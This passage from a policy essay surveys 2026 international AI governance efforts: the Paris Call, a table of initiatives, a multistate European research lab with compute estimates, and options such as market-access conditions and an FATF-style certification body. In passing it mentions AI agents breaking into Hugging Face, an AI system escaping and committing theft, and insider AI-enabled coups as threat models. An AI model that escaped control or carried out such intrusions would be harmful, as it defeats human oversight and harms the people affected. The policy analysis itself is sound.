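Some of the most important absentees joined the next effort. On 9 November, France hosted a remote meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. Nine companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, three of the five American developers with the most computing power, did not.

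The Paris Call is more specific than the September call. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to provide mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who want to report a serious danger. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes safeguards from open-weight models.

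The wording weakens several of these promises. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which may require nothing new of them. The signatories promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help with reporting incidents across borders. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is hard to reconcile with a strict common standard.

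The Paris Call also leaves supervision to each country's own authorities. That could help against a chief executive who tried to seize power, since his employees could report him to those authorities. It would not help against a government that misused AI, because that government would be supervising itself.

The other agreements and appeals of 2026 were narrower still. The table sets them beside the larger ones.

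| Initiative | Does it build, inspect or declare? | Who is bound? | Which danger could it reduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (from December 2025) | Declares, and coordinates supply | Nobody in law | Independent building, by keeping supplies from rivals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | Founds an organisation for cooperation and standards | The states that join | None directly, judging by its stated aims |
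| Norwegian and Finnish call (September) | Declares | Nobody | Independent building, if it leads to real verification |
| Talks between the United States and China (September) | Declares, and opens a channel for incidents | Nobody | None of the four, but it could limit an accident |
| White House accord (September) | Declares, with promises of outside auditors | Nobody in law | Takeover from inside one of the six companies |
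| Scientists' letter (13 October) | Asks for a body to set standards and record failures | Nobody | Theft by an AI system that escapes |
| Paris Call (November) | Declares | Nobody in law | Takeover from inside a company, and misuse of open-weight models |
| Bridgetown summit, Barbados (November) | Guterres asks for independent oversight in 2027 | Nobody | Depends on what governments create |
| European Future AI Initiative (December) | Builds | The states that join its consortium | None directly, but it could reduce dependence on one supplier |

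The column on who is bound is discouraging, but the speed of signing is not. Within four months of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face in July, 24 countries had signed at least one of the two calls. Britain's position changed most. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a much vaguer declaration at a Paris summit, although about 60 countries, including China, supported it, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. Britain became one of the 24 signatories in November 2026, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

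The allies in MacAskill's plan are also closer to forming a bargaining bloc than he assumed. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed the September call, and Britain and Japan signed in Paris. Of his eight allies, only New Zealand and South Korea signed neither. But signing a statement about safety is a much smaller step than threatening to withhold chip-making machines, and neither text commits the six to bargain together.

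Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, with billions in fines and prison for executives. This would be faster, but the American government has shown little interest in doing it, and no existing law gives one country a say over another's AI project.

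### A laboratory that belongs to several states

On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris. It will include a non-profit laboratory, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

The legal structure resembles part of what Bengio proposed. Libnanews reports that the states are setting up a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form for projects that several EU members run together. The consortium will pool public computing power and own the laboratory, which will be a nonprofit European company. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Scientists and entrepreneurs on an advisory committee will help choose its leaders. Other states can join the consortium later.

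Unlike Bengio's laboratories, the one described in Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Its researchers will study simulation, new ways of training AI, and models that predict how physical objects behave. They also intend to work openly, whereas Bengio's laboratories would keep much of their progress secret. The founders have not yet decided how to license the results. If they publish everything, nobody will be able to seize the discoveries, but the laboratory will also lose the ability to withhold them from anyone.

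The laboratory's budget is small and only partly cash. The French presidency puts the resources for the first phase at more than a billion euros. Private partners have promised about 800 million of this over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. The main partners are the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026) reported on a single AMD investment roughly nine times as large as everything the two companies have promised the laboratory.

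The seven governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, could have supplied the same number of hours in two and a half days.

It is possible to estimate what the laboratory could train. If the chips were H100s working at half speed, a year's allocation would provide

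10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations.

Even if the laboratory spent the whole year on one model, it would reach less than a fifth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. The real figure would be lower, because many teams will share the time and the public computers are in different places. But the full-year figure is 180 times the limit in the MIRI treaty, so a ban of that kind would apply to this laboratory too.

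The EU's larger plans are still modest by American standards. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that the European Commission wants up to seven very large data centres, funded by up to 10 billion euros of public money and at least 20 billion from investors. Construction should begin in 2027. Large American technology companies plan to spend more than 600 billion dollars on data centres in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the European laboratory's first billion in less than a day. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed to spend an average of about 52 billion dollars a year on computing.

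An Airbus for AGI is therefore not yet a credible threat. Several governments might still learn from the laboratory how to own a research organisation together, and it could grow if one of its new methods worked unusually well. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, explained Europe's new investments partly by saying that the United States and China had restricted access to their technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). American restrictions seem to be pushing allies to build their own technology, which makes a later agreement among equals slightly more likely and a joint project on American terms less likely.

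### Waiting for Washington

A US-led project is the only current option that could take control of the leading models soon. It would cover most of the world's computing power from the first day. Belfield's version could begin before a treaty, since allies could buy into one pilot training run by contract.

The current American government does not want such a body. President Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). His vice president had promised in 2025 that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States. MacAskill's project would not break that promise, since it would have half its data centres there and would probably hire an American developer. A president could present it as a way to make American leadership permanent, which might work in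 Washington but would alarm the allies who were supposed to provide the restraint.

A serious disaster might change American policy within weeks. The break-ins of 2026 give some idea of what would follow. They quickly led to statements, safety pauses by companies and emergency restrictions, but not to any sharing of control. A frightened government may find it quicker to take over a company than to negotiate with eight other governments. Planning ahead would help only if the plan were short enough to adopt in an emergency and the allies had already agreed on what they would demand.

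### Selling safety for market access

Countries without leading developers could set conditions for anyone who wants to sell AI to them. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan required the same tests, few companies would want to give up all four markets. The group would not need American consent, and it could start by writing into law the promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made in Paris. Smaller partnerships are also forming. In the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), Canada and Norway agreed to work together on AI and "sovereign" technology.

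This approach is weak because it covers only products. If a company used its best model only internally, to speed up its own research, a European regulator would have nothing to ban. Davidson's three routes to an AI-enabled coup all begin with internal models. The group could try to close this gap by refusing all products from any developer that did not let inspectors see its unreleased systems. That is a large demand, and the American government might forbid companies to comply, as it did in effect when it asked them to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

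Market access is therefore better leverage for inspection than for joint ownership. A developer might accept auditors from five countries to keep its customers, but it would be very unlikely to hand over its weights. A profitable AGI might also make foreign customers less important to it.

### A body modelled on financial regulation

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and his colleagues proposed a way to organise such pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They want an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforced them on its developers. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries.

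One proposed model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and it published its 40 recommendations within a year. It cannot fine anyone, but it assesses countries and publishes a list of those that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were both on the list in the early 2020s, and each tightened its controls and came off it within three years.

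This record makes Trager's approach the most promising of the three for a group that wants to act soon. A few large economies could begin, others would have a reason to join, and nobody would have to share model weights. A country that feared for its secrets could use its own inspectors, and the international body would check only how well those inspectors did their work. Guterres's 2027 deadline would be demanding but possible for such an organisation, though hopeless for a joint laboratory.

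The financial precedent also suggests that an AI organisation would be strictest with the countries that matter least. In 2016 the Task Force found that the United States failed its standard on identifying who really owns companies, yet the United States stayed off the list. Banks can stop dealing with a small country, but they cannot do without the dollar. An AI organisation would be just as reluctant to refuse certification to the country that supplies most of the world's best models.

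The Task Force has also not stopped money laundering. It can be useful even while a great deal of dirty money gets through, because each case does limited damage. If one uncontrolled AI project could release an engineered virus or let its owner take over a country, a system that caught nine out of ten such projects would not be good enough. Trager and his colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, so a government that built its most dangerous systems in a military programme could keep its certificate.
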